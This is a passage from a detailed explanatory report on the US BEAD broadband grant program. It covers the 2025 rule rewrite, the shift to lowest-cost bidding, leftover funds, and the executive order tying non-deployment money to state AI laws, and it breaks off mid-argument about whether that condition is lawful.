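# The 2025 rewrite of US broadband grant rules (BEAD) and its link to state AI laws

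## What is the BEAD program, and what could states spend its money on?

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, is a $42.45 billion federal grant program to bring high-speed internet to parts of the United States that lack it. Congress created it in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 and assigned it to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. It is the largest single federal investment in broadband infrastructure so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The 56 grant recipients are the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The law's term for them is "eligible entities", but nearly everyone calls them states.

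In June 2025 NTIA rewrote the program's rules and withdrew its approval for all non-construction spending. Six months later a presidential order directed the Commerce Department to deny the leftover money to states whose artificial intelligence laws it judged "onerous". The disputes over both actions concern what Congress allowed states to spend the money on in the 2021 law.

NTIA grants BEAD money to a state, which holds a competition in which internet providers bid to serve particular homes and businesses. The winner receives a subgrant, builds the network and sells service to the households on it. The provider or the state normally has to cover at least 25 percent of a project's cost with non-federal money, except in high-cost areas or where NTIA waives the match. In return, the provider must offer at least 100 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 20 for uploads, keep outages to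 48 hours a year on average, and sell at least one low-cost plan. It must also start service within four years, though a state can extend that deadline.

These terms come from *Grants for broadband deployment*, section 1702 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, which contains the BEAD statute. Under that section, an unserved location has no broadband, or no reliable service with speeds of at least 25 Mbps down and 3 Mbps up and a delay short enough for video calls. An underserved location meets that standard but lacks reliable service at 100/20 Mbps.

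Congress left NTIA to define "reliable" in coordination with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2022 NTIA decided that satellite service did not count as reliable, and neither did wireless service that runs only on unlicensed airwaves, such as those Wi-Fi uses. A farmhouse with a working 150 Mbps satellite connection could therefore still count as unserved.

### How the money was divided

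Congress allowed NTIA to keep up to 2 percent for administration and fixed a formula for the rest. Each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico starts with $100 million, and the four smaller territories split another $100 million. Ten percent of the appropriation then follows each state's share of the unserved locations in high-cost areas, such as remote or mountainous ones. Everything that remains, roughly $32 billion, follows its share of all unserved locations. For a state, then:

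allocation ≈ $100 million + $4.245 billion × (h / H) + $32 billion × (u / U)

Here h is the number of unserved locations in the state's high-cost areas, u is the number of unserved locations in the whole state, and H and U are the national totals.

The Department of Commerce announced each recipient's allocation in a June 2023 press release. Texas got the most, $3.3 billion. The District of Columbia, which had very few unserved locations, got $100.7 million, barely more than its guaranteed minimum, and the U.S. Virgin Islands got $27.1 million. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows state technology policy, counted 19 states that were to receive at least $1 billion each.

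The formula is based mainly on the number of unserved locations. It excludes underserved locations, and construction costs affect it only through the 10 percent for high-cost areas. From the start, then, a state that received low bids could finish its network with substantial money left over. If a state doesn't use its full allocation by the deadline, the statute requires NTIA to redistribute the unused amount to other states with approved final plans, in proportion to their unserved locations.

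### What the statute lets states buy

Subsection (f) of the statute lists the purposes for which a state may award subgrants:

1. building networks in areas where at least 80 percent of locations are unserved or underserved;
2. connecting "community anchor institutions", such as schools, libraries and hospitals, that lack gigabit service;
3. data collection, broadband mapping and planning;
4. internet and Wi-Fi equipment, or cheaper service, inside apartment buildings, with priority for buildings that have many unserved households or stand in poor areas;
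5. broadband adoption, including programs that provide affordable devices;
6. any other use that the head of NTIA finds necessary to further the program's goals.

Subsection (f) lists construction first among the six uses but does not rank them. Subsection (h) sets priorities only among construction awards. A state must put unserved areas first, then underserved areas once it has certified that it will cover every unserved location, and then anchor institutions. The rule that construction comes before the other uses appears in what the administration told states in 2023. The Department of Commerce said money left "once deployment goals are met" could go to access, adoption and equity.

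The sixth item depends on a finding by NTIA's head, but the items on planning, apartment buildings and adoption do not. NTIA must still approve a state's spending proposal, and one of the tests for approval is whether the spending is in the public interest. The scope of that test later became a serious question.

BEAD is a construction program, but it could also pay for laptops because the stated purpose of its grants is to "bridge the digital divide", the gap between people who have broadband and people who do not. A cable along the road does little for a family that cannot pay the monthly bill or has no computer. In one of the law's findings, Congress stressed that people needed affordable as well as fast broadband to work and learn from home during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress also required each state's first proposal to set out objectives for closing the divide, economic growth and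 job creation, as well as for building networks.

The statute permits uses other than construction, such as adoption programs and reduced-cost service in apartment buildings (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). States included non-construction activities in their first proposals, and NTIA approved them. When NTIA approved Louisiana's full plan in January 2025, it named adoption, training and workforce development as uses for any money left after construction.

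### The 2022 rules

NTIA published the original rules, formally a Notice of Funding Opportunity, in May 2022. Congress had left many details for the agency to decide, and the agency used that discretion broadly.

The most expensive choice was which technology to favor. The statute requires states to favor "priority broadband projects", whose networks can "easily scale speeds over time" and support 5G and later wireless services, but it doesn't name a technology. NTIA ruled that only fiber-optic cable running to the customer's premises met the definition. It reasoned that the owner of a fiber network can make it faster by replacing the equipment at the ends, without digging up the cable, and that wireless towers themselves depend on fiber. Other wired services and licensed wireless ranked below fiber, and satellite and unlicensed wireless came last. Each state had to set a cost per location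 above which it could choose a cheaper technology, and NTIA told states to set that figure "as high as possible". Nevada chose $200,000. Its plan ended up with 24 project areas that cost $100,000 or more per location, which critics later cited as the worst result of the fiber preference.

Under the statute, states are to give priority to providers that have a record of obeying federal employment law and plan to keep doing so. To carry this out, the 2022 rules required a workforce plan from each bidder. Bidders had to disclose whether their workforce was unionized and, if not, list job titles, workforce size, safety training and required licenses.

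The climate rules had a weaker legal basis. States had to show how they had used federal and state tools to assess weather and climate risks to new networks. The statute requires providers to follow best practices for "reliability and resilience", but the Congressional Research Service notes that NTIA cited no basis in the law for the climate requirement.

Congress's affordability requirements were hard to reconcile. The law requires every provider to offer a low-cost plan, which the state defines with NTIA's approval, but it gives NTIA no authority to regulate rates. NTIA offered a model plan at $30 a month or less including taxes and fees ($75 on tribal lands), with no data caps. Some members of Congress called this indirect rate regulation. They had a point if NTIA would approve only states that named a price, though it is hard to see how an agency could judge whether a plan is "low-cost"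 without considering its price. NTIA also required each state to write a separate affordability plan for middle-class households.

Congress required states, at a minimum, to let local governments submit plans and comment on the state's proposals. As it had with labor, NTIA added to the requirements, telling states to consult representatives of various demographic groups.

### How far states had got by spring 2025

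A state had to complete several stages before it could spend its full allocation. It first filed a letter of intent and received planning money, up to $5 million for most states. After NTIA announced the allocations, the state submitted an initial proposal that identified the eligible locations and explained how it would choose providers. NTIA released at least 20 percent of the money when it approved this proposal. Local governments, nonprofits and providers could then challenge the list of locations, and the state had to publish the corrected list at least 60 days before it allocated construction money. Finally, the state held the competition among providers and submitted the results in a final proposal. NTIA released the rest of the money when it approved that proposal.

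The dates here follow the Congressional Research Service's timeline.

| Step | Origin of the requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA issues the rules | Statute, within 180 days of enactment | May 2022 |
| States receive planning money | Statute | August 2022 to June 2023 |
| FCC releases its official coverage map | Statute, before NTIA can allocate by formula | May 30, 2023 |
| NTIA notifies states of their sums | Statute | June 30, 2023 |
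| NTIA approves initial proposals | Statute; NTIA added to the contents | All 56 by November 19, 2024 |
| States close their portals for challenges | Statute | All by January 3, 2025 |
| NTIA approves final proposals | Statute; NTIA set a 365-day deadline | Three by January 16, 2025 |

Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada were the only states whose final proposals NTIA approved before the change of administration on January 20, 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves Nevada’s $416 Million in BEAD Money* reported at the time. Louisiana's approval came first, on January 13, for a plan to connect 140,030 homes and businesses. According to NTIA's *Biden-Harris Administration Approves Louisiana’s “Internet for All” Final Proposal* (2025), approval was the last step the statute required before the state could sign contracts, and new connections would begin that year. Delaware's approval followed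 a day later. Republicans were already attacking the program's preference for fiber.

*The BEAD program begins to bear fruit* (2025), from the broadband-access nonprofit Connected Nation, describes most other states as well behind. The *BEAD Grants* page on the commercial site BroadbandNow counted 26 states that had started choosing providers by January. By then, NTIA had legally committed ("obligated") the whole $42.45 billion to the states, but almost none of it had reached the companies that would build the networks.

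### Why nothing had been built

Critics blamed the 2022 rules for BEAD's slow progress. NTIA's *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program*, the Restructuring Notice issued under new leadership on June 6, 2025, gives the fullest official version of their case. NTIA complained that BEAD had not "put a single shovel in the ground" since 2021, and attributed this to burdens that Congress never enacted. It cited letters from Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Susan Collins, from industry associations and from the Texas comptroller. Much of the detailed complaint is about costs and missing bidders more than delay. NTIA said that labor rules raised costs and that price expectations kept some providers from applying. Its clearest complaint about delay was that local consultation held up the states' plans.

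Defenders answered that Congress had made the program slow on purpose. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts believe the long sequence of approvals was meant, at least in part, to prevent the waste and fraud seen in earlier broadband programs. Defenders could also point to the new FCC coverage map. Congress had tied the allocations to it, and many would-be recipients contested the map and got it revised before NTIA divided the money.

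The timeline supports the defenders on the first half of the delay. More than nineteen months passed between the signing of the law and the notice of each state's allocation, about half of the time to Louisiana's final approval. NTIA could not have calculated the allocations without the map, whatever its rules on unions or climate. Responsibility for the second half is harder to assign. The statute required the proposals, the challenges and the competition, but NTIA decided how much each proposal had to contain, and it took until November 2024 to approve the last of the initial ones. Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada finished under the same rules as everyone else, so the rules did not make the job impossible, though they may have slowed it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributed the delay as of March 2025 largely to required steps that many states had not completed, and did not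 divide the blame between the law and NTIA's rules.

A Commerce Department review caused the last few months of delay. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the "rigorous review" of BEAD on March 5, 2025, and NTIA paused the program from March through June while the department carried it out, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Louisiana had received its approval about seven weeks before the review began.

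## What did the June 2025 notice change, and what resulted?

NTIA published the Restructuring Notice on June 6, 2025, at the end of its three-month pause. The notice required states to hold a new competition, the Benefit of the Bargain round, for every eligible location, but states did not have to repeat the early stages of the program, such as the challenges to their location lists. NTIA would approve only final plans that followed the new terms.

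### The requirements NTIA removed

NTIA deleted its 2022 rules on labor, climate, local consultation and middle-class affordability. It also dropped a ban on data caps, a requirement to sell wholesale access to funded networks, and a rule that made states justify choosing a conventional company over a rival bidder such as a city. NTIA kept weaker versions of the requirements that the statute imposed. A bidder now satisfies the labor-law condition by certifying that it complies. Providers must still offer a low-cost plan, but they set the price, and NTIA bars states from setting it.

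NTIA prohibited states from imposing any of the deleted requirements on BEAD providers, and a state whose own law conflicted with the notice had to ask NTIA for a waiver.

The notice removed the preference for fiber, the most expensive of the rules it dropped. Under the new definition, a priority project must offer speeds of at least 100/20 Mbps with latency (delay) of at most 100 milliseconds, and be able to "easily scale speeds over time", as the statute requires. Providers using fiber, cable, wireless or low-Earth-orbit satellites could all apply. A state could deny a bid priority status only if the project could not meet the definition in the area it would serve, and NTIA reserved the right to overrule the state.

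Since the statute names no technology, NTIA had good grounds for dropping its finding that only fiber qualified. But NTIA set no numerical standard for "easily scale", which left states little basis for rejecting a satellite bid.

NTIA told states to cancel any provisional choice of providers. It also rescinded its approval of the final plans of Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, saying the plans "no longer effectuate the goals of the Program or the agency priorities". In a footnote, NTIA cited as its authority 2 CFR 200.340(a)(2), a government-wide grant regulation that each BEAD award incorporates. That regulation covers the termination of awards, but NTIA used it to withdraw approval of the plans while leaving the awards in place.

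The notice gave each state only 30 days to request a correction to its initial proposal and 90 days, until September 4, to submit a final proposal with the results of the new round. NTIA promised to finish its review within 90 days of submission. A state could not start choosing providers until NTIA had approved its correction. According to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Approves Updated BEAD Initial Proposals From All 56 States and Territories* (2025), NTIA announced on July 21 that it had approved all the corrections. The last states approved had about six weeks to run the whole competition.

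### How the new scoring worked

Among competing priority bids, a state had to choose the combination of projects with the lowest total cost to BEAD. The provider's own contribution does not count toward that cost. For a single bid:

cost per location = (total project cost − provider's contribution) / number of locations

States could consider factors other than cost only when comparing bids within 15 percent of the cheapest. Those factors were a binding early completion date, the network's speed and other technical capabilities, and whether the bidder had been a provisional winner before June. Each state could weight them as it chose.

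Here is an invented example. Three companies bid to serve the same 200 farmhouses, and the state accepts all three bids as priority projects.

| Bid | Total cost | Provider pays | BEAD pays | BEAD cost per location | Above the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1,500 | n/a |
| Fiber A | $900,000 | $570,000 | $330,000 | $1,650 | 10% |
| Fiber B | $1,600,000 | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $6,000 | 300% |

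The band ends at $1,725 per location. Fiber A falls inside it, so the state may choose Fiber A over the satellite company because its network is faster. Fiber B is above the band and can't win, even if it promises to finish in a year. Without Fiber A, the satellite company would have the only bid in the band and would win without any comparison of quality. Fiber A can bid this low only because it pays almost two-thirds of the cost itself, as a company might if it already had cable nearby.

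If the state finds that satellite service is not a priority project in this area, Fiber A would win outright instead, because priority projects come first. If Fiber A had not bid, Fiber B would win unless its cost was "excessive". NTIA set no dollar figure for "excessive" and kept the right to reject a state's choice on that ground too.

### Section 5 and the money for other uses

Choosing the cheapest bids was likely to leave money unspent, and section 5 of the notice stopped states from spending it. NTIA put "allowable non-deployment purposes" under review and rescinded its approval of every non-deployment activity in the states' initial proposals. It refused to reimburse any costs that a state incurred on those activities after June 6. A state that thought it was owed money for earlier costs had to raise it with NTIA and the federal grants office. NTIA promised "updated guidance in the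 future" but gave no date.

NTIA withdrew permission to spend money on these uses, and section 5 cites no legal authority for doing so. NTIA did not declare the uses unlawful, which would have been hard to reconcile with a statute that lists them. It also did not cut any state's allocation or send the money back to the Treasury.

NTIA also told states that their final proposals needed to describe only construction. Together with the paragraph, this meant a state could now win approval of its final proposal and still have no approved use for most of its allocation.

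### What the new round produced

NTIA approved the first 18 plans in November 2025 and had approved 50 by February 9, 2026. Illinois came last, on August 25. Clark reports in *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* that NTIA kept sending Illinois's plan back because the state had not found enough "efficiencies".

The approved plans commit $18.19 billion to construction and cover 3.79 million locations, according to *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (Neenan, 2026). That is about $4,800 per location. The plans call for fiber at 63 percent of locations, satellite at 22 percent, and technologies such as ground-based wireless and cable at the rest.

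The technology mix varies widely by state. Satellite accounts for 8 percent of locations in Illinois and 27 percent in California, according to Quinlan's *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals* (2026). Colorado's plans changed more than most. The early ones were about 70 percent fiber, and the final one was about 50 percent satellite, according to the law firm Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025).

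The usual figure for the leftover money, $21 billion, is NTIA's estimate from December 2025, when it had approved only 32 plans (NTIA, 2025). Subtracting the construction awards from the full $42.45 billion leaves about $24 billion, or a little over $23 billion after the 2 percent that NTIA may keep for administration. The states' administrative costs may explain some of the remaining difference.

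The table shows that the amount of leftover money varied widely among states. The Texas figures come from Briefly's *NTIA Approves Texas' BEAD Final Proposal*, Nebraska's from The Gilmer Mirror's *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers* (2026), Illinois's from Quinlan, and the other two from Cooley. Delaware's are from its August 2025 draft.

| State | Allocation | Construction awards | Left over | Share left |
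|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $3.31 billion | $1.26 billion | $2.05 billion | 62% |
| Louisiana | $1.36 billion | $498 million | $860 million | 63% |
| Illinois | about $1.0 billion | $831 million | $169 million | 17% |
| Nebraska | $405 million | $57 million | $348 million | 86% |
| Delaware | about $107 million | $13.4 million | $94 million | 87% |

The June 2025 notice accounts for only part of the leftover money, although NTIA calls the money savings from its reforms and House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) blamed the same reforms, writing in March that the sum was so large because NTIA had imposed "cheap, ephemeral, and less reliable" technologies on the states. Under Congress's formula, some states were always going to have money left. Delaware had 87 percent of its allocation left without using satellites. Verizon and Comcast agreed to serve about 4,700 locations there with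 fiber and cable and to pay part of the cost. In Texas, the number of eligible locations changed between the allocation and the final plan. In the notice, NTIA also told states to remove locations that already had adequate wireless service over unlicensed airwaves, which shortened the lists of eligible locations.

A fairer measure compares a state's new awards with its own earlier ones. Briefly's *A Mixed Bag* quotes Arkansas's broadband director, Glen Howie, as saying that the state's new awards total $308.3 million, over $275 million less than under the previous version of the program. If he is right, the new rules cut the cost of Arkansas's plan by almost half.

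### Was it faster, and was it better?

NTIA argues that besides saving money, the new rules brought in more bidders, sped up construction and treated all technologies alike. It reported a "surge" in participation, competition and private matching money in the first 32 states it approved.

The claim about speed is weak for the three states that had finished. Louisiana won approval in January 2025, lost it in June and won it again in November, for about 124,000 locations instead of 140,000. NTIA had expected its first new connections in 2025. The first came in May 2026, when a wireless company connected a household in Nebraska, according to the consulting firm Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026).

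The comparison is harder for the other states because nobody knows how long they would have taken under the old rules. NTIA missed its own 90-day target for many plans. In early December, 90 days after the September deadline, 24 plans still lacked approval, and the last was approved more than 14 months after the notice. Still, the program got much further than it had before. Stateside counted 54 states with signed award agreements in 2026.

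State offices reacted differently. Howie presented Arkansas's result as a success, and Louisiana's broadband director, Veneeth Iyengar, said in November 2025 that construction could start within weeks. Other states had to discard months of work. Route Fifty's *BEAD changes broke the law, federal watchdog finds* (2026) says the order to redo their plans threw states "for a loop." By May 2026, Nebraska had signed contracts covering 88 percent of its 14,032 eligible locations, according to the Nebraska Broadband Office's *Nebraska Advances BEAD Program with Seven Signed Subgrant Agreements* (2026).

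Some providers withdrew. Amazon, which runs the program's second satellite network, pulled out of its Nebraska award without explanation. In *Starlink Walks Away from BEAD* (POTs and PANs, 2026), industry consultant Doug Dawson writes that many companies that were ready to accept awards withdrew once the new rules reduced the amounts, though he doesn't say how many.

Critics also object to satellite networks because they divide their capacity among all the customers in an area and their owners have to keep launching satellites to maintain them. NTIA answers that a household needs 100/20 Mbps service and taxpayers should not pay $100,000 to give it more. That argument is persuasive for the most remote houses, but less so where fiber cost somewhat more than 15 percent above the satellite bid, because the scoring did not let states judge whether the better network was worth the difference.

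### The Government Accountability Office's decision

Four days after its release, Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether NTIA should have sent the notice to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then use a fast procedure to disapprove the rule.

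On December 16, 2025, GAO decided that the notice was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as Bennet's question had implied (decision B-337604, *U.S. Department of Commerce, National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, 2025). The Act covers agency statements that have future effect and implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. GAO reasoned that the notice qualified because NTIA used it to redefine priority projects, change how states must judge bids and order a new round of bidding. GAO also found that none of the Act's three exceptions applied, because the notice covered all 56 recipients rather than one named party, did not concern NTIA's internal management, and went beyond agency procedure by substantially affecting the rights and obligations of states and providers. NTIA had not sent Congress a report on the notice, and the Commerce Department never gave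 GAO its legal views.

On GAO's reading, the notice could not lawfully have taken effect, but the decision changed little in practice. GAO cannot strike down a rule, and Cooley notes that courts cannot enforce the Act's requirements either. NTIA could fix the defect by submitting the notice late. Congress could then void the notice, which was the administration's own policy, only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. *NTIA Needed to Run New BEAD Rules Past Congress* (Daneman, Tayloe and Buskirk, 2025) reported that the communications lawyer David Bronston also thought the decision was probably not enough to undo the changes. Jade Piros de Carvalho, a former head of Kansas's broadband office, said on LinkedIn that it "all seems a little too late", according to Route Fifty.

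A company that lost an award could still sue on other grounds, for example that NTIA had no authority to order the rebidding or failed to explain it properly. Cooley considered Louisiana, Nevada and Delaware the most likely places for such a case, because NTIA had already approved their plans. Other states could argue that a provisional winner never had a right to the money. No one had reported a lawsuit by December 22, 2025. Neither Congress nor a court stopped the rebidding in the months that followed, and NTIA was still approving plans under the notice in August 2026.

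### Starlink gives up the money and keeps the locations

The largest satellite winner was SpaceX, which owns Starlink. *Fiber ISPs, Advocates Don't Like SpaceX's BEAD Deal* (Neenan, 2026) reports a Connected Nation tally that put its awards at about $738 million for 476,000 homes and businesses. That is about $1,550 per location, a third of the program's average. The money was meant to pay for the extra capacity needed to guarantee those customers BEAD's minimum service.

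In January 2026, SpaceX told state offices that participation could become "untenable" without exemptions from some rules. It objected to financial reporting designed for construction projects. It also refused to pay for a replacement provider if it defaulted, since that might cost tens of times what it was receiving. NTIA denied the exemptions, and SpaceX later signed contracts with several states.

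*SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost* (Neenan, 2026) reports that NTIA accepted a different arrangement on November 23, 2026, under which SpaceX would take $0 and keep its locations. A new model contract still requires SpaceX to meet BEAD's service and testing requirements but exempts it from the financial reporting and default penalties. A state can sign that contract or seek new bids at a price "comparable" to what SpaceX would have received. An NTIA official said that contracts SpaceX had already signed would no longer apply, though it was unclear how they would end. State officials told Neenan that the order surprised them, but one confirmed that the contract disputes were real.

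NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said the deal could save taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars and connect people sooner. Hearn (2026), in *FBA Urges NTIA to Reopen Starlink BEAD Locations to Competition*, puts the savings at about $660 million if states agree. Opponents think holding the locations is worth more to SpaceX than the grant, because other companies cannot get federal money to build there while SpaceX holds them. A BEAD commitment can last 14 years, with four to start service and ten to maintain it. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, a nonprofit, told Neenan that Starlink's network already existed, so BEAD never had a reason to pay for it.

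Garner's point supports NTIA's decision not to pay, but not to keep the locations closed. States can reopen them in theory, and the NTIA official thought Amazon or a ground-based wireless company might match SpaceX's price. Fiber companies almost certainly cannot match it at $1,550 per location. If SpaceX fails to deliver, replacing it could cost many times its original bid, and the model contract drops the default penalties that states had wanted as protection and SpaceX had objected to.

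Nebraska's broadband office was still considering its options in late November, according to The Gilmer Mirror. If a state signs, NTIA takes back the money set aside for Starlink and decides what "other priorities" to spend it on. Dawson of POTs and PANs expects NTIA to add this money to the rest of the leftover funds.

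## How did leftover broadband money become tied to state AI laws, and is the condition lawful?

The idea of using BEAD money to stop states from regulating AI began in Congress, before there was any leftover money to withhold. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars such a bill from including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another aim. A plain ban on state laws was unlikely to pass that test, according to *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

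Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, attached the ban to a grant program instead. On June 5, a day before NTIA issued the Restructuring Notice, he released text that would put the moratorium into the BEAD statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported the next day that states that regulated AI could lose BEAD money NTIA had already committed to them.

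Cruz revised the text several times in the next four weeks.

| Date (2025) | Version | Length of ban | BEAD money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | House bill | 10 years | None |
| June 5 | First Senate text | 10 years | Existing grants |
| June 25 | "Temporary pause" | 10 years | $500 million in new money, and arguably all existing grants |
| June 30 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | 5 years | The new money, plus the existing grant of any state that took some of it and then broke the pause |
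| July 1 | Senate removes the section | None | None |

Cruz presented the June 25 version as an "optional $500 million state AI program" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. But the pause covered any state receiving money "under this section", which meant the entire BEAD statute. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, thought a court would most likely apply the pause to all $42.45 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional program would be unlikely to do.

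The Center for American Progress thought a new draft on June 27 fixed most of this. Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. The compromise text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, let states keep enforcing general laws on matters such as child online safety and the use of a person's likeness, if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that Lutnick could still force states to accept the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did. Cruz's office said she was "still wrong", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

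The deal collapsed within a day or so. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", Cruz withdrew the compromise, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to delete the whole section. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz voted to delete it and that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The margin therefore overstates how many senators disliked the idea. Still, Congress had considered making BEAD money depend on state AI policy and had not enacted it.

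### From the leaked draft to the signed order

On November 19, 2025, the AI news site Transformer published a draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The draft revived the link between BEAD money and state AI laws without going through Congress. By then NTIA was approving the states' cheaper construction plans, which left a large sum that could be withheld. Roth, NTIA's head, said in early December that she expected states to be allowed to spend what they had saved. President Trump signed the AI order about a week later, on December 11.

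The final order is almost the same in substance as the draft, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI. The changes Bullock considers significant mostly affect the order's message. The draft criticized a California law by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. The White House cut both passages and added a reference to protecting children.

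The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The funding condition depends on two documents that the Commerce Department had to produce within 90 days, by March 11, 2026.

Section 4 requires the Commerce Secretary to publish the first document, an evaluation of existing state AI laws. It must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy of "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Trump did not define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", and laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary can add other laws. The disclosure criterion is odd for a Commerce Department list because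 officials must decide a constitutional question that courts would normally settle.

Section 5(a) requires NTIA to issue the second document, the AI funding notice. The notice must make any state with a listed law "ineligible for non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The last phrase requires NTIA to go as far as it legally can, but if the BEAD statute permits no such condition, the order requires none. NTIA must also explain in the notice how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens BEAD networks, the growth of AI applications that need fast connections, and the goal of universal service. NTIA missed the March deadline.

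### What the condition covers

The condition applies only to the money left over after construction awards. NTIA put that amount at about $21 billion, 42 times the new money in Cruz's compromise. Under the order, a state's share of the leftover money is at risk even if the state hasn't opted in to anything.

The order describes the money in two ways that do not quite match. The notice is to set conditions for "remaining funding" that was "saved through" the Benefit of the Bargain reforms, but the sentence on AI laws refers to "non-deployment funds". Some states would have had money left under any rules, and they could argue that section 5(a) does not cover that part of their balance because the reforms did not save it. NTIA could answer that the sentence on AI laws covers non-deployment funds without limiting them to savings from the reforms.

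Section 5(a) does not adjust the penalty to fit the law, so a single listed statute would cost a state its entire leftover balance. Trump did not say where the withheld money would go, but under the BEAD statute's rule on unused money, it would eventually go to other states.

Section 5(b) requires agencies to review their other discretionary grant programs, in which officials choose the recipients, and determine whether they may attach a similar condition. A state with an offending law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money. Section 5(a) does not mention that option for BEAD, although NTIA could presumably offer it. Bullock notes that discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives to state and local governments. He expects most of these grants to remain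 free of the condition, because Congress wrote none of the programs with AI laws in mind.

Child safety laws have less protection than press coverage of the order suggested. Section 8 asks White House officials to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, but says the draft must not override laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so Commerce could still list a child safety law as onerous and NTIA could withhold money because of it. Some conservative commentators consider that outcome unrealistic. Bullock replies that the child safety category is vague, and that states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety laws.

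### The state laws thought to be at risk

Colorado's SB 24-205 is the only state law Trump singles out in the order. It requires companies that build or use certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as an automated hiring tool that unlawfully disfavors applicants of one race. Trump complains in the order that the law may force models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes. Bullock thinks it is a bad law but finds this argument unconvincing, because the act covers only discrimination that is already unlawful and none of its requirements call for untruthful output. The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, and in May Colorado's legislature was considering a bill to amend it, SB 26-189, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

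Bullock also expected Commerce to target two laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of these models to write and publish safety protocols. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed later in December 2025, is a similar transparency law. Both would fall under the disclosure criterion if Commerce concluded that they compel speech unconstitutionally. Bullock first thought it "virtually certain" that Commerce would target SB 53, but he lowered that to "merely probable" after the White House removed its criticism of the law from the draft.

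California has the most to lose if Commerce reads "onerous" broadly. It has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But at least 38 states have passed some kind of AI law, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). Blair Levin, a telecommunications analyst and former FCC chief of staff, expected both Republican and Democratic states to press Commerce for a narrow definition.

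### Can NTIA add a condition that Congress did not write?

Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but an agency can do so only if Congress has given it that power. The BEAD statute does not mention AI, so the administration must rely on the statute's general language. The order cites subsections (e) and (f), which cover NTIA's approval of state plans and the permitted uses of the money.

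The administration has a reasonable argument that the condition is lawful. Since June 2025, no state has had permission to spend leftover money on anything but construction. To get permission, a state must show NTIA that its proposed use is "in the public interest" and "effectuates the purposes" of the law. The administration can argue that people pay for fast connections to use online services, a growing share of which are AI services. If state laws drive those services away, fewer people will use the networks and the public will get less for its money. The sixth permitted use also depends entirely on what NTIA's head finds "necessary". Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, told Broadband Breakfast that the statute gives the agency's chief a lot of leeway and that a challenge on this ground could be difficult.

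McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, makes the most detailed case against this reading. He works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and formerly advised the deputy commerce secretary. He first argues that under subsection (e), NTIA judges "the use of funds proposed". NTIA can therefore consider whether a laptop program is a sensible way to get people online, but in his view a state's law on AI safety protocols is not a use of funds.

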